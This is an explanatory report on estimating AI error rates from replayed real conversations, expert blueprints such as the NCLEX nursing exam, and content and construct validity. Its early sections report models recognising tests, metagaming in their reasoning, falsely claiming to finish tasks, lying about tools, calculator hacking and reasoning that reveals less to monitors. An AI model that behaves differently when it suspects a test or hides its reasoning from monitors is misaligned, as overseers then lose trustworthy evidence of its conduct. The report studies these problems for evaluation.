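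The median environment error had fallen to a factor of 1.2, measured by replaying GPT-5.5's own traffic. This figure excludes errors from changes in what users ask. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before the model's release, but couldn't check them fairly because it had since changed the simulation so much. Evaluators who want to learn from their forecasts therefore have to keep the old procedure running until they have the real results.

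### Simulating tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can act, because the files and services involved will have changed by the time of the test. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, which they had excluded from the main study. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

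To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of each session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge was itself a version of GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned the simulator against it over eight rounds, so another judge might notice more differences.

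OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a lower figure for this later model. A judge mistook Astra's simulated sessions for the real ones 42.6% of the time. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Because both models faced the same tasks and simulated tools, this comparison is more reliable than either rate on its own.

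### When a model recognises a test

Replay may also help evaluate models that behave differently when they detect a test. Replayed conversations should be harder to identify as tests than invented ones, because real users wrote the messages.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They had separate copies of the model read complete transcripts and judge whether each came from real use or from a test. They also used a monitor to search the model's written reasoning for *metagaming*, meaning thoughts about how someone would grade or oversee its work.

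| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| SWE-Bench (software issues) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seem to have made most of the conventional tests recognizable. The real conversations that looked like tests were often from people trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

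A model may identify a test when asked but not think about being tested while it works. The judges labelled almost every AIME transcript a test, but the model's reasoning rarely mentioned grading. Neither measure shows how much a model's behaviour changed. The comparison also made replay look as natural as possible because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model tested before release has to continue conversations that another model began.

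Results for Astra are less reassuring. In the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI considers the 0.76% figure a poor comparison because the original sessions came from several models, and reports almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated use. After OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced such suspicions, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. However, this method misses suspicions that a model doesn't write down, and OpenAI found in the same report that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's.

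### Using public conversations

Outside evaluators have no access to a developer's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent logs. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a given way, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

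A factor of 2.44 is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. It is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not for the clinic's evaluator to determine whether a new model's error rate was 2% or 4%. WildChat also matches patients' messages much less closely than it matches the general ChatGPT traffic OpenAI tested it against.

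In a companion blog post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) added GPT-5 and an older model, o3, and used 19 categories. They found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the real ones, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Old prompts can also reveal a new model's failures. WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the models in the original conversations had never shown that behaviour.

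The forecasts were much worse in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors there about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, which include these six, so they must have calculated the two figures differently. The finding that forecasts were worse in the agent-related categories is still more trustworthy than the 37-fold figure, because a separate statistical test also found significantly larger errors there and WildChat's short conversations contain little agent work.

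Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1 for the three models in the paper, and from 3.6 to 4.0 for the five in the blog post. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to see doubts that appear only in the reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They also had no real failure rates for the other companies' models, so the agreement between the two tests doesn't show that either predicts what happens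 in use.

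## Writing prompts to an expert blueprint

A usage log shows how often people make each kind of request, but not how much each kind matters, and a new product has no log at all. An evaluator can instead ask people who know the work what a test should contain. Professional licensing bodies have done this for decades, recording the result in a *blueprint*, a table that sets the kinds of task in an examination and their proportions. A licensing body must be able to defend those proportions, because failing the examination keeps people out of a profession. A taxonomy may have the same categories, but an evaluator can set its quotas to suit a budget.

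### How the US nursing examination gets its content

Registered nurses in the United States must pass the NCLEX-RN exam. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which runs the exam, uses a *practice analysis*, a study of what newly licensed nurses do at work, to help decide its content. NCSBN's *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025) describes the most recent one.

The study began with a panel of ten nurses who were new to the job or worked with nurses who were. NCSBN asked each of them to collect activity logs from at least four newly licensed nurses. The panel used these logs, job descriptions, earlier lists and their own knowledge to write a list of 149 activities, such as "Perform emergency care procedures". They tried to make the activities equally specific and avoid overlaps.

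In April and May 2024, NCSBN sent a survey to 23,747 randomly chosen people who had recently passed the examination. To keep the survey short, NCSBN gave each person one of six forms with 24 or 25 activities. It got 4,471 replies, or 19.0% of the surveys that reached someone. It then removed 574 people, including those who worked fewer than 20 hours a week, which left 3,897 nurses and a usable response rate of 16.5%. Only about 250 to 430 of these nurses rated each activity.

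The nurses answered three questions about each activity:

| Question | Scale |
|---|---|
| How often did you do this on your last day of work? | "Never performed in work setting", or 0 times to 5 times or more |
| How important is it for patients' safety? | 1 (not important) to 5 (critically important) |
| How relevant is clinical judgment to it? | 1 (not relevant) to 4 (essential) |

Frequency and importance can differ a lot. Emergency procedures averaged 2.29 for frequency and 4.55 for importance, while using approved terminology in records averaged 4.67 and 4.35.

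According to NCSBN's *The Life Cycle of the NCLEX Test Plan*, an examination committee then drafts a test plan in October, regulators comment on it from January, and NCSBN's delegates vote on it in August. The plan takes effect the following April, two years after the survey, and the cycle repeats every three years. The current plan runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2029, according to NCLEX's *Test Plans*, so the survey behind it will be almost five years old when the plan expires. Item writers draft questions for each category in the plan, and reviewers check them before they count towards a candidate's result.

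| Category | Share of nurses' reported time, 2024 | Share of questions, 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Management of care | 15.1% | 15–21% |
| Safety and infection prevention | 12.2% | 10–16% |
| Health promotion | 11.4% | 6–12% |
| Psychosocial care | 11.2% | 6–12% |
| Basic care and comfort | 12.3% | 6–12% |
| Medicines and infusions | 12.1% | 13–19% |
| Reducing the risk of complications | 11.8% | 9–15% |
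| Managing physical illness | 14.0% | 11–17% |

Nurses spend about as much time on basic care as on medicines, but the examination has nearly twice as many questions on medicines, using the midpoint of each range. This is probably because mistakes with medicines are so dangerous. Nurses rated preparing and administering medicines the most important of all 149 activities, with an average of 4.91.

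NCSBN sets the ranges using expert opinion and comments from regulators as well as the survey, rather than calculating them from the survey with a formula. The slides in NCSBN (2025) show that it kept the percentages from the 2023 plan. The reported times had barely changed since the previous survey in 2021, so there was little reason to change the percentages.

### Frequency weights and importance weights

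Many practice analyses combine the two ratings by multiplying them. Suppose the clinic's evaluator knows the shares of the four message types and asks a panel of nurses to rate each type's importance from 1 to 5. She has a budget of 500 prompts.

| Message type | Share of messages | Importance | Share × importance | Prompts by frequency | Prompts by frequency × importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
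| Administration | 60% | 1 | 60 | 300 | 152 |
| Medication | 25% | 3 | 75 | 125 | 189 |
| Symptoms | 12% | 4 | 48 | 60 | 121 |
| Possible emergencies | 3% | 5 | 15 | 15 | 38 |
| Total | 100% | | 198 | 500 | 500 |

The assistant's expected error rate on the first blueprint is 3.16%, the same as its domain error rate. On the second, it is 5.27%, even though the assistant hasn't changed and patients won't encounter errors any more often.

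The 5.27% depends on what the panel thinks is important. If the nurses rated an emergency 20 because someone could die, the figure would rise to 8.0%. Data about the clinic's messages couldn't show which figure was right. A score under importance weights is a judgment about priorities, applied to measured error rates. That can be what the clinic network needs. The rival assistant from the first section, which handles emergencies better and parking worse, has a higher domain error rate, at 3.76%, but a lower weighted error rate on the second blueprint, at 4.48%. But the network shouldn't tell patients that 5.27% of answers are wrong.

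Multiplying also assumes that a message rated 4 matters exactly twice as much as one rated 2, but few raters mean that. It also gives more influence to whichever rating varies more. In the nursing survey, average importance across all respondents ranged only from 3.35 to 4.91, while average frequency ranged from 0.59 to 4.88. If NCSBN multiplied the two, frequency would largely determine the result, even though the point of asking about importance is to correct for frequency.

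Frequency ratings can also be a poor substitute for counts. NCSBN's scale stops at "5 times or more", so a nurse who does something 50 times a day gives the same answer as one who does it five times. Suppose a nurse at the clinic handles 100 messages a day in the usual mix. She would tick "5 times or more" for administration, medication and symptoms, and "3 times" for emergencies. Weights based on those answers would make emergencies 17% of the test instead of 3%, and the assistant's measured error rate would be 6.9%. The scale is good enough to decide whether an activity belongs in an examination, but an evaluator who wants a domain error rate should ask for counts.

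### From examinations to AI benchmarks

Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, adapted a method from educational testing, evidence-centered design, to AI benchmarks. Benchmark builders first state which systems they want to test, who will use the results, and how those people should interpret them. They then make decisions in five modules:

- *Capability*: what the benchmark measures, and why that suits its intended use.
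- *Content*: the pool of available test items.
- *Adaptation*: the instructions and conditions under which a model answers.
- *Assembly*: which items from the pool the test includes, and whether they provide enough evidence.
- *Evidence*: how to score each response and combine the scores.

Builders use a worksheet of 20 questions to describe each choice in every module, justify it and provide evidence for it. Liu, Blodgett and colleagues filled in the worksheet for three well-known benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, and found that the builders had left many choices without justification or supporting evidence.

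The framework does not prescribe who writes the prompts. Experts might help define the capabilities or check whether the items measure them, but it doesn't require a survey of practitioners. The assembly module is about having enough evidence on each capability, not matching the proportions in real use. The clinic's evaluator could include equal numbers of each message type in her set and still answer all 20 questions well, as long as she didn't intend the result as a forecast.

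Benchmarks that do involve experts give them quite different jobs.

| Benchmark | Who chose the content | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the grading criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (2025) | OpenAI, working with physicians | Mostly a language model | Physicians |
| HealthBench Professional (2026) | Physicians through their own chats, then OpenAI's filters | Physicians | Physicians |
| L2-Bench (2026) | Researchers, from professional frameworks | A language model and human authors, with expert review | The same team, based on practitioners' expectations |
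| Journalism study (2025) | Journalists and researchers | Researchers | Researchers, after discussions with journalists |

#### HealthBench and its professional edition

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). It contains 5,000 simulated conversations, some with members of the public and some with health professionals. The physicians contributed mainly by writing the grading criteria. They wrote 48,562 different criteria, under seven themes such as emergency referrals (National Law Review, *HealthBench*). Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a reply either meets it or doesn't (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). A language model, GPT-4.1, applies the criteria.

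The physicians' expertise makes HealthBench better evidence of what counts as a good reply than of what patients ask. Its score is also not an error rate. Suppose each of the clinic's graded replies could earn 20 points, four of them for telling the patient when to call an ambulance. An assistant that always left this out but did everything else well would score 80%, even though all its replies were unsafe. The experts' priorities therefore also affect the score through the points within each task. An evaluator who wants an error rate has to add a rule for which missed criteria make a reply wrong.

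In April 2026, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for clinicians along with HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 tasks in three areas: consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). Physicians wrote the conversations and scored them in several stages, according to Becker's Physician Leadership (*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). In each task, the model receives a clinician's conversation and writes the next reply (*InclusionMed*, 2026), so the tasks are prefixes in the sense used earlier.

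Here the experts are also the users. A physician who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction writes the way physicians write to chatbots, which removes much of the usual doubt about prompts written by experts. The proportions are less representative, because OpenAI raised the share of difficult tasks by a factor of about 3.5 when it chose the 525 tasks from about 15,000 candidates. As with WildBench, this makes errors look more common than they are in use, but an evaluator who has recorded the size of the increase can correct for it with weights.

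#### L2-Bench

In *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested how well models help with teaching English as a second language. They took their categories from five frameworks that language teachers already use, then revised the categories with experts and a pilot study. This produced 12 competencies, such as lesson planning and giving feedback, divided into 31 subcompetencies. The frameworks play a similar role to the nurses' list of activities, but they describe what good teachers should be able to do, not how often teachers do it.

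A team of people and a language model then drafted 1,000 tasks, varying details such as the learners' age and the school's resources. They wrote the tasks in batches of up to 144, with 12 for each competency, and used experts' comments on one batch to improve the next. Because the competencies have about equal weight, the overall score is roughly an average over them. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 85.5%. That score doesn't measure how often the model would fail teachers in practice, because they may ask for lesson plans far more often than for help with assessment.

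#### What journalists wanted to test

Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, came closest to the nursing method's survey. Before a one-day workshop, the 23 participants from journalism rated how important it was to test AI on various journalistic tasks and values, from 1 to 7. The team drew on the ratings and earlier research to choose six uses, including summarising and fact-checking, and six values, including accuracy and transparency. Small groups then discussed how they would test each one. The team used the discussions to build a prototype for one of the uses, extracting information from documents.

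The ratings measured only importance, so they can't provide frequency weights. The researchers also invited people with experience of AI tools. Only three of the 23 were reporters by job title, and five worked at academic institutions. This is a reasonable group for finding out what could go wrong with AI in a newsroom, but it is too small and unusual for estimating what most journalists ask AI to do.

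### How far to trust the experts

Professionals tend to write tidier prompts than the public. A blueprint doesn't prevent this, and neither did quotas in the earlier example of the nurse who wrote too many clear emergency messages. One answer is to have experts select material instead of inventing it. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses expert-curated cases from real clinical practice, with identifying details removed. The clinic's nurses could similarly fill the blueprint with patients' old emails, or ask patients to describe their last problem in their own words.

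#### Remembering how often things happen

Experts are also unreliable about frequency. In the nursing study, NCSBN asked its panel to estimate the average ratings that newly licensed nurses would give. By a count of the published ratings, the panel's frequency estimates were off by more than half a point for 49 of the 149 activities, while its importance estimates were that far off for only 12. For example, the panel assumed that emergency procedures were part of the job in every setting, but about a fifth of the nurses answered that nobody performed them in theirs. Clinics could therefore rely more on a few experts for importance than for frequency.

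NCSBN's main safeguard is to ask many nurses about one recent day. That should work better than asking what they usually do, but it still relies on memory. The nurses reported an average of 42 hours of activity for their last shift, which averaged about 12.5 hours. NCSBN explains that nurses do several things at once, such as teaching a patient while giving medicine, and it rescaled the hours into shares that add up to 100%. The explanation is plausible, but the shares all fall between 11% and 15%, so they may reflect overlap between the categories more than how nurses spend their day.

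Most nurses also didn't reply. NCSBN surveyed some of the nonrespondents and found similar ratings, except for the frequency of a few activities. This is only partly reassuring, because nurses who ignored both requests are still missing. Once a deployment log exists, it is better evidence of frequency, and an evaluator can keep the experts' ratings for importance.

#### Disagreement

Practitioners who graded answers for L2-Bench agreed on 89.8% of their pass-or-fail decisions, but their agreement beyond chance (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.362 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both figures can be right if the graders passed about 91% of the criteria, because two people who each passed 91% at random would agree about 84% of the time. The graders' actual agreement would then be only about 6 percentage points above chance.

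Edgell and colleagues reply that teaching involves difficult judgments, that disagreement can be informative, and that the high raw agreement shows a shared idea of good work. The first two points are fair, but the third is weak because chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. The practitioners also passed the benchmark's reference answers on only 80.9% of the criteria, so it's hard to say what a perfect score would mean. Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that the 1.4-point gap between the top two models could be due to such errors.

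They also found that some practitioners were consistently stricter than others. This matters little when the same people compare two models, because their strictness affects both, but it matters much more when they estimate an error rate. If one of the clinic's nurses fails 3% of replies and a stricter colleague fails 6% of the same replies, both may rank two assistants identically, but the network still doesn't know how often its assistant is wrong.

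#### Work and requests

A practice analysis describes a whole job, but people ask an AI system to do only part of it. Suctioning a patient's airway is on the nurses' list, but nobody will ask a chatbot to do it. People also ask about things that no job description includes. For example, a patient's question about parking had no obvious place in MedHELM's classification of medical work.

Li, Hagar and colleagues partly avoided this by asking about tasks for AI, and HealthBench Professional avoids more of it by starting with clinicians' chats. The problem is also smaller when the system takes over a job that consists of answering requests. Before launch, the clinic's evaluator could ask the receptionists and nurses who answer patients' messages to tally one day's messages instead of recalling them. The tallies would describe nearly the same requests that the assistant will receive, at least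 until patients learn that it replies at night and start asking it things they wouldn't have asked a nurse.

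## Checking content validity

Once the clinic's evaluator has finished the prompt set, she can ask experts to check how well it represents the intended domain. *Content validity* is the degree to which a test's items are relevant to the stated domain and cover it. The main authority on such checks is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American associations (AERA, APA and NCME) publish jointly. According to its first chapter, *Validity*, only an interpretation of scores for a particular use can be valid, not the test itself. The same 500 prompts could support a claim about the clinic's patients but be useless for a claim about patients on a hospital ward.

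### Relevance and coverage

Testing specialists call what a test's designers want to measure the *construct*. For the clinic's evaluator, the construct is how well the assistant answers patients' messages.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A prompt belongs to the domain | "I missed last night's tablet. Should I take two today?" is relevant. "Which enzyme does simvastatin inhibit?" is not, because patients don't ask it. |
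| Coverage | The set includes every important kind of request | Besides the missed tablet, the set has questions about side effects, refills and mixing medicines. |
| Construct underrepresentation | The set leaves out an important part of the domain | Every medication prompt is about side effects, so nothing resembles "Can I take ibuprofen with this?" |
| Construct-irrelevant variance | Scores depend on something outside the domain | The missed-tablet question ends with "Reply with one letter, A to D", and the assistant loses the mark for giving the right advice in a sentence. |

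Underrepresentation can make an assistant look better or worse than it is. In the earlier example, keeping only the medication questions that a program could check lowered the assistant's measured error rate on them from 4% to 1%.

### Rating each prompt

In 1975, C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to summarise experts' opinions of an item. Each expert calls it essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. The *content validity ratio* is:

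CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

The guide *Calculating CVR* defines nₑ as the number of experts who call the item essential and N as the total number who rated it. If nine of ten nurses call a prompt essential, its ratio is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. If five do, the ratio is 0, and if none do, it is −1.

Some agreement happens by chance. If ten nurses tossed coins instead of reading the prompts, at least eight would call a given prompt essential 5.5% of the time, and at least nine would do so 1.1% of the time, so it makes sense to require nine votes from a panel of ten. Even then, about five prompts in a set of 500 would pass if the nurses voted by coin toss.

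The *content validity index* is the average ratio over all items, according to Statistics By Jim. Suppose ten nurses review five prompts, and the numbers who call each prompt essential are ten, nine, eight, five and four. The ratios are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0 and −0.2, so the index is 0.44. If the evaluator deletes the last two prompts, the index rises to 0.8. But deleting prompts can't improve coverage, and one of those two may have been the only prompt about a bill.

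Lawshe's question suits an examination, in which each item stands for something a worker must know. It is a poor fit for a random sample of messages, because no single question about parking is essential when another would do just as well. If the nurses voted every administration message out of a sample in natural proportions, the expected error rate on the remaining messages would be 6.4%, about twice the domain error rate. For messages from a log, the evaluator should ask the nurses only whether each one fits her definition of the domain.

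### Matching prompts to the blueprint

Judges who did not write the prompts can also check whether each prompt belongs in its category. *Validity evidence based on test content* (Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, 2014) describes a matching task in which judges read each item and choose the content area and level of thinking they believe it tests. The evaluator then compares their choices with the blueprint. The paper recommends at least ten judges and cites a rule that an item fits its category if seven out of ten agree.

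They illustrate the method with made-up results for a mathematics test. Between 88% and 94% of the items in each content area passed a 70% threshold, but only 63% of the items meant to test analysis, synthesis and evaluation did. The clinic's evaluator might see the same pattern, since nurses can tell whether a question is about medication more easily than whether it is hard.

Suppose she has 40 prompts labelled as possible emergencies, and the nurses place 12 of them under symptoms. If the nurses are right, and the assistant gets 8% of those 12 wrong and 20% of the other 28, she will measure an emergency error rate of 16.4% instead of 20%. She would then need 12 new emergency prompts. But perhaps her definition doesn't specify whether chest pain that stopped yesterday counts as a possible emergency. If so, she should rewrite the definition and repeat the exercise.

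*Validity* says developers should report how they chose and trained their experts, whether the experts worked independently, and how far they agreed. If ten nurses settle their answers in a meeting, the evaluator should count the result as one opinion. Developers should also justify any use of importance or frequency in choosing content, so the clinic's evaluator would need to justify multiplying the two if she did so.

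### Gaps that item ratings miss

For a licensing test such as the NCLEX, *Validity* suggests that experts sort the items into categories and then judge whether the whole set is representative. They need to do both because ratings of individual items don't show what the set is missing. If the nurses call all 500 prompts essential, the content validity index is a perfect 1, even if patients send photographs every day and none of the prompts includes one. Statistics By Jim likewise warns that Lawshe's ratio does not identify missing parts of a domain.

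In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (September 2026), Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues had a language model write questions for American science standards and kept 2,228 of them after automatic checks. Ambarwati, who had taught science for ten years and had no part in generating the questions, reviewed 240. She judged that 236 (98.3%) matched their standards and found no wrong answers in the key.

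But none of the 240 had a diagram or a graph, and none asked students to interpret data, although some of the standards require it. Ambarwati also listed 31 individual standards that no question in her sample addressed, all numbered five or higher within their subject area. That pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, so either the model or the selection of questions for review probably favoured the top of each list. Schroeder and colleagues caution that the full benchmark may include the missing standards.

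To find gaps, an evaluator has to start with the domain and look for matching items. American schools do this in *alignment* studies, where judges compare a test with the curriculum standards it should cover. The clinic's evaluator could take 100 recent messages not used to build her set and ask a nurse whether each has a close counterpart among the prompts. If 12 have none, roughly 12% of the domain is missing. Before showing the nurse the prompts, the evaluator should ask her to list the problems patients write about, because the nurse could easily accept the set's categories after reading 500 examples.

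### Searching benchmarks for missing items

It is impractical to read tens of thousands of benchmark items to check whether they cover a particular use. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this purpose. The user enters a use, such as "writing programming functions", and a language model writes three test questions for it in the formats that benchmarks use, because these resemble real items more closely than a short description does. The tool then finds the most similar items among 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites, and a language model removes the obviously irrelevant ones. A search takes about five seconds.

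For academic subjects, a model judge rated 89% of the top 20 results at least partly relevant, compared with 53% for a keyword search. For everyday tasks, such as getting winter gardening tips, the figure was 56%, perhaps because benchmarks contain few such items.

Ten practitioners then made 4,260 relevance judgments, which broadly supported the tool but were less favourable in places. For uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, the practitioners gave the results an average relevance of 0.58 out of 1, while the model judge gave them 0.88. For academic subjects, the practitioners' average was 0.96, but they checked only the ten subjects that the model judge had scored highest. The practitioners agreed with one another only slightly to moderately beyond chance.

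To look for gaps, Diddee and colleagues searched for six variants of each of 20 broad skills. The model judge rated 86.7% of the results fully relevant when they searched for tasks that involve writing a function in Python, but only 28.6% for Java and 10.0% for Go. A high "programming" score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model writes Go. The percentages are shares of search results, so they don't measure exactly how scarce Go tasks are, and they depend on the model judge's ratings. But a keyword search found similar gaps, so the tool's search method probably did not cause them.

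The researchers also ranked eight models on the items the tool found and on benchmarks built for the same use. Some rankings agreed and others reversed. On questions about Hinduism, the models that did best on a multiple-choice quiz could rank near the bottom when completing a passage. A search for "solving puzzles" returned a request for help with a first crossword, while the dedicated benchmark has questions about coloured objects on a desk. Experts who rate relevance by topic could approve both items without noticing that they require different abilities.

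### How much content evidence proves

Samuel Messick, an influential theorist of testing, objected in 1989 that content evidence concerns the test, while validity concerns what the scores mean. Suppose two assistants each get 3% of a well-chosen set wrong, but one of them saw the prompts and correct answers during training. That assistant's score may reflect memory, and it could do much worse on next week's messages. The nurses' ratings of the prompts are the same for both assistants, so no panel can detect this problem by reading the prompts.

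The 2014 standards follow Messick. *Validity* avoids the term "content validity" and treats test content as one of several sources of evidence, along with how test takers reach their answers and how well scores predict outside results.

Sireci and Faulkner-Bond accept the logic of the objection but keep the term because practitioners understand it, and they consider the dispute mostly one about names. They also quote a better defence of the term, Lennon's 1956 definition of content validity as the extent to which a person's *responses* to a test are a representative sample of their responses to all the situations of interest. That definition is about performance, which is close to what the clinic's evaluator wants to know. Her report that the assistant gets about 3% of patients' messages wrong is a claim about how it performs, not about whether it understands medicine.

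The defence works as long as the claim stays that narrow. *Validity* acknowledges that content evidence can support a claim that a test represents a particular curriculum, even if nobody has shown that its scores predict anything. A developer who also claims that high scorers will succeed in a later course needs separate evidence. Even the narrow claim holds only if the assistant treats test prompts like real messages, which it may not do if it has memorised the answers or recognises the test.

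Michael Kane, who had modelled test items as a sample from a domain in 1982, later developed an *argument-based* approach that makes these requirements explicit. Whoever makes a claim sets out each inference that leads from the score to its use, and finds evidence for each one. For the clinic network, the argument might look like this:

| Inference | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
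| From answers to a score | The grader marks answers correctly | Comparison with independent marks by clinicians |
| From the score to similar prompts | Another set built the same way would give a similar result | Random selection and enough prompts |
| From similar prompts to real use | The prompts and test conditions resemble those in the clinics | Content checks, and comparison with error rates after release |
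| From real use to a decision | An error rate of about 3% is low enough to do without a nurse's review | The harm that errors cause, and how often nurses make them |

Content checks help mainly with the inference from similar prompts to real use, and strong evidence there can't make up for missing evidence elsewhere.

### Exam questions and hospital records

Because hospitals keep records of real cases, researchers can test whether a model's performance on a medical benchmark predicts its performance in real use. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) did this for MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing examination. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten notes written by doctors at a large academic hospital, each with the same drug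 or diagnosis in its assessment and plan. They then tested seven models on both the questions and the matched cases.

These are the results for four of the models. The last column is calculated from the other three, assuming that every question counts equally.

| Model | Correct on MedQA | Correct on hospital cases | Hospital cases, after a correct MedQA answer | Hospital cases, after a wrong MedQA answer |
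|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

MedQA scores were a poor guide to the models' accuracy on the hospital cases and to which model to choose. Llama 3 ranked sixth of the seven models on MedQA but first on the hospital cases.

Alaa and colleagues also conclude that a correct MedQA answer does not strongly predict success on similar real cases, because the fourth column is only a little higher than the third. But the third column includes the cases in the fourth, which hides part of the relationship, so comparing the last two columns is fairer. GPT-4's results in those columns are almost the same, but PMY MedLlama did about five times as well on the cases that matched its correct answers. The benchmark therefore does help predict which cases some models will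 get right.

The researchers also compared content, using software to find the medical concepts in each text and sorting the questions and notes into 15 kinds of clinical situation. MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment, and its short patient descriptions contained far fewer concepts than real notes, which include many irrelevant details. The researchers suggest that this simplicity could explain the drop in accuracy. But the hospital cases also had no answer options, and every model did worse on MedQA itself when the researchers added more options. The study therefore can't separate the effect of content from the effect of format.

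GPT-4 also often failed to give an answer on the hospital notes. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that two cases with the same answer may not be clinically similar. The models are several generations old, so the accuracies are out of date, but the method is still useful. A hospital could run the same comparison on its own records and publish only the results. This would help others judge how far to trust a benchmark without exposing any patient's data.

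### Whether a capability needs a theory

Many developers want to claim more than an error rate. For example, they say that a model can reason, and people then expect it to do well on all sorts of problems. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that representative sampling is not enough for such claims, because nobody can sample from "reasoning" before deciding what it includes.

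His solution comes from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. A *nomological network* is a theory of how a capability relates to particular tasks and to other capabilities. Freiesleben would have researchers proceed as follows:

1. Write down the network. In one established theory of human abilities, reasoning includes tasks such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and people who reason well also tend to have good working memory.
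2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that its items represent the task, that its scores agree with those of other benchmarks for the same task, and that they predict the relevant outcomes.
3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average for the capability.
4. Test many models, and check whether the scores correlate as the theory predicts. Reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores but not, for instance, with emotional intelligence.

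Freiesleben prefers this to two rival accounts. The psychologist Denny Borsboom requires that a capability exist and cause the test scores, which is hard to show for a language model. Messick's and Kane's approach avoids that problem, but in Freiesleben's view it gives researchers too little help working out what a word like "reasoning" means.

The theory describes people, so it may not apply to language models. If a model has excellent reasoning scores and terrible working-memory scores, the benchmarks may be bad, or the two abilities may not go together in language models. Freiesleben acknowledges both possibilities and would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. That is reasonable for now, but researchers who always blamed the benchmarks would never find out if the theory were wrong.

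The clinic's evaluator can estimate a domain error rate without such a network. Freiesleben himself cites Kane's distinction between observable attributes and theoretical constructs, and typically only the constructs need a network. The evaluator must still justify her definition of an error, and Freiesleben counts that justification as part of content validity too.

A theoretical network would become relevant if the clinics wanted to use the assistant on a hospital ward because it had shown good "clinical reasoning" with patients' messages. The evaluator has no sample of requests from the ward, so the case for using the assistant there would depend on a theory of what clinical reasoning is and why it should carry over to the ward.

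## Calculating a domain error rate and its uncertainty

The clinic's evaluator can use the formulas below to estimate the domain error rate and how far chance may have moved that estimate, provided she drew her prompts at random with known chances of selection. If she picked them some other way, the formulas still give a result, but the margin of error omits the bias in her choices.

The usual measure of chance variation is the *standard error*, which is roughly how far estimates from repeated samples typically fall from their average. For n messages drawn independently at random from a domain with error rate p, it is:

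SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

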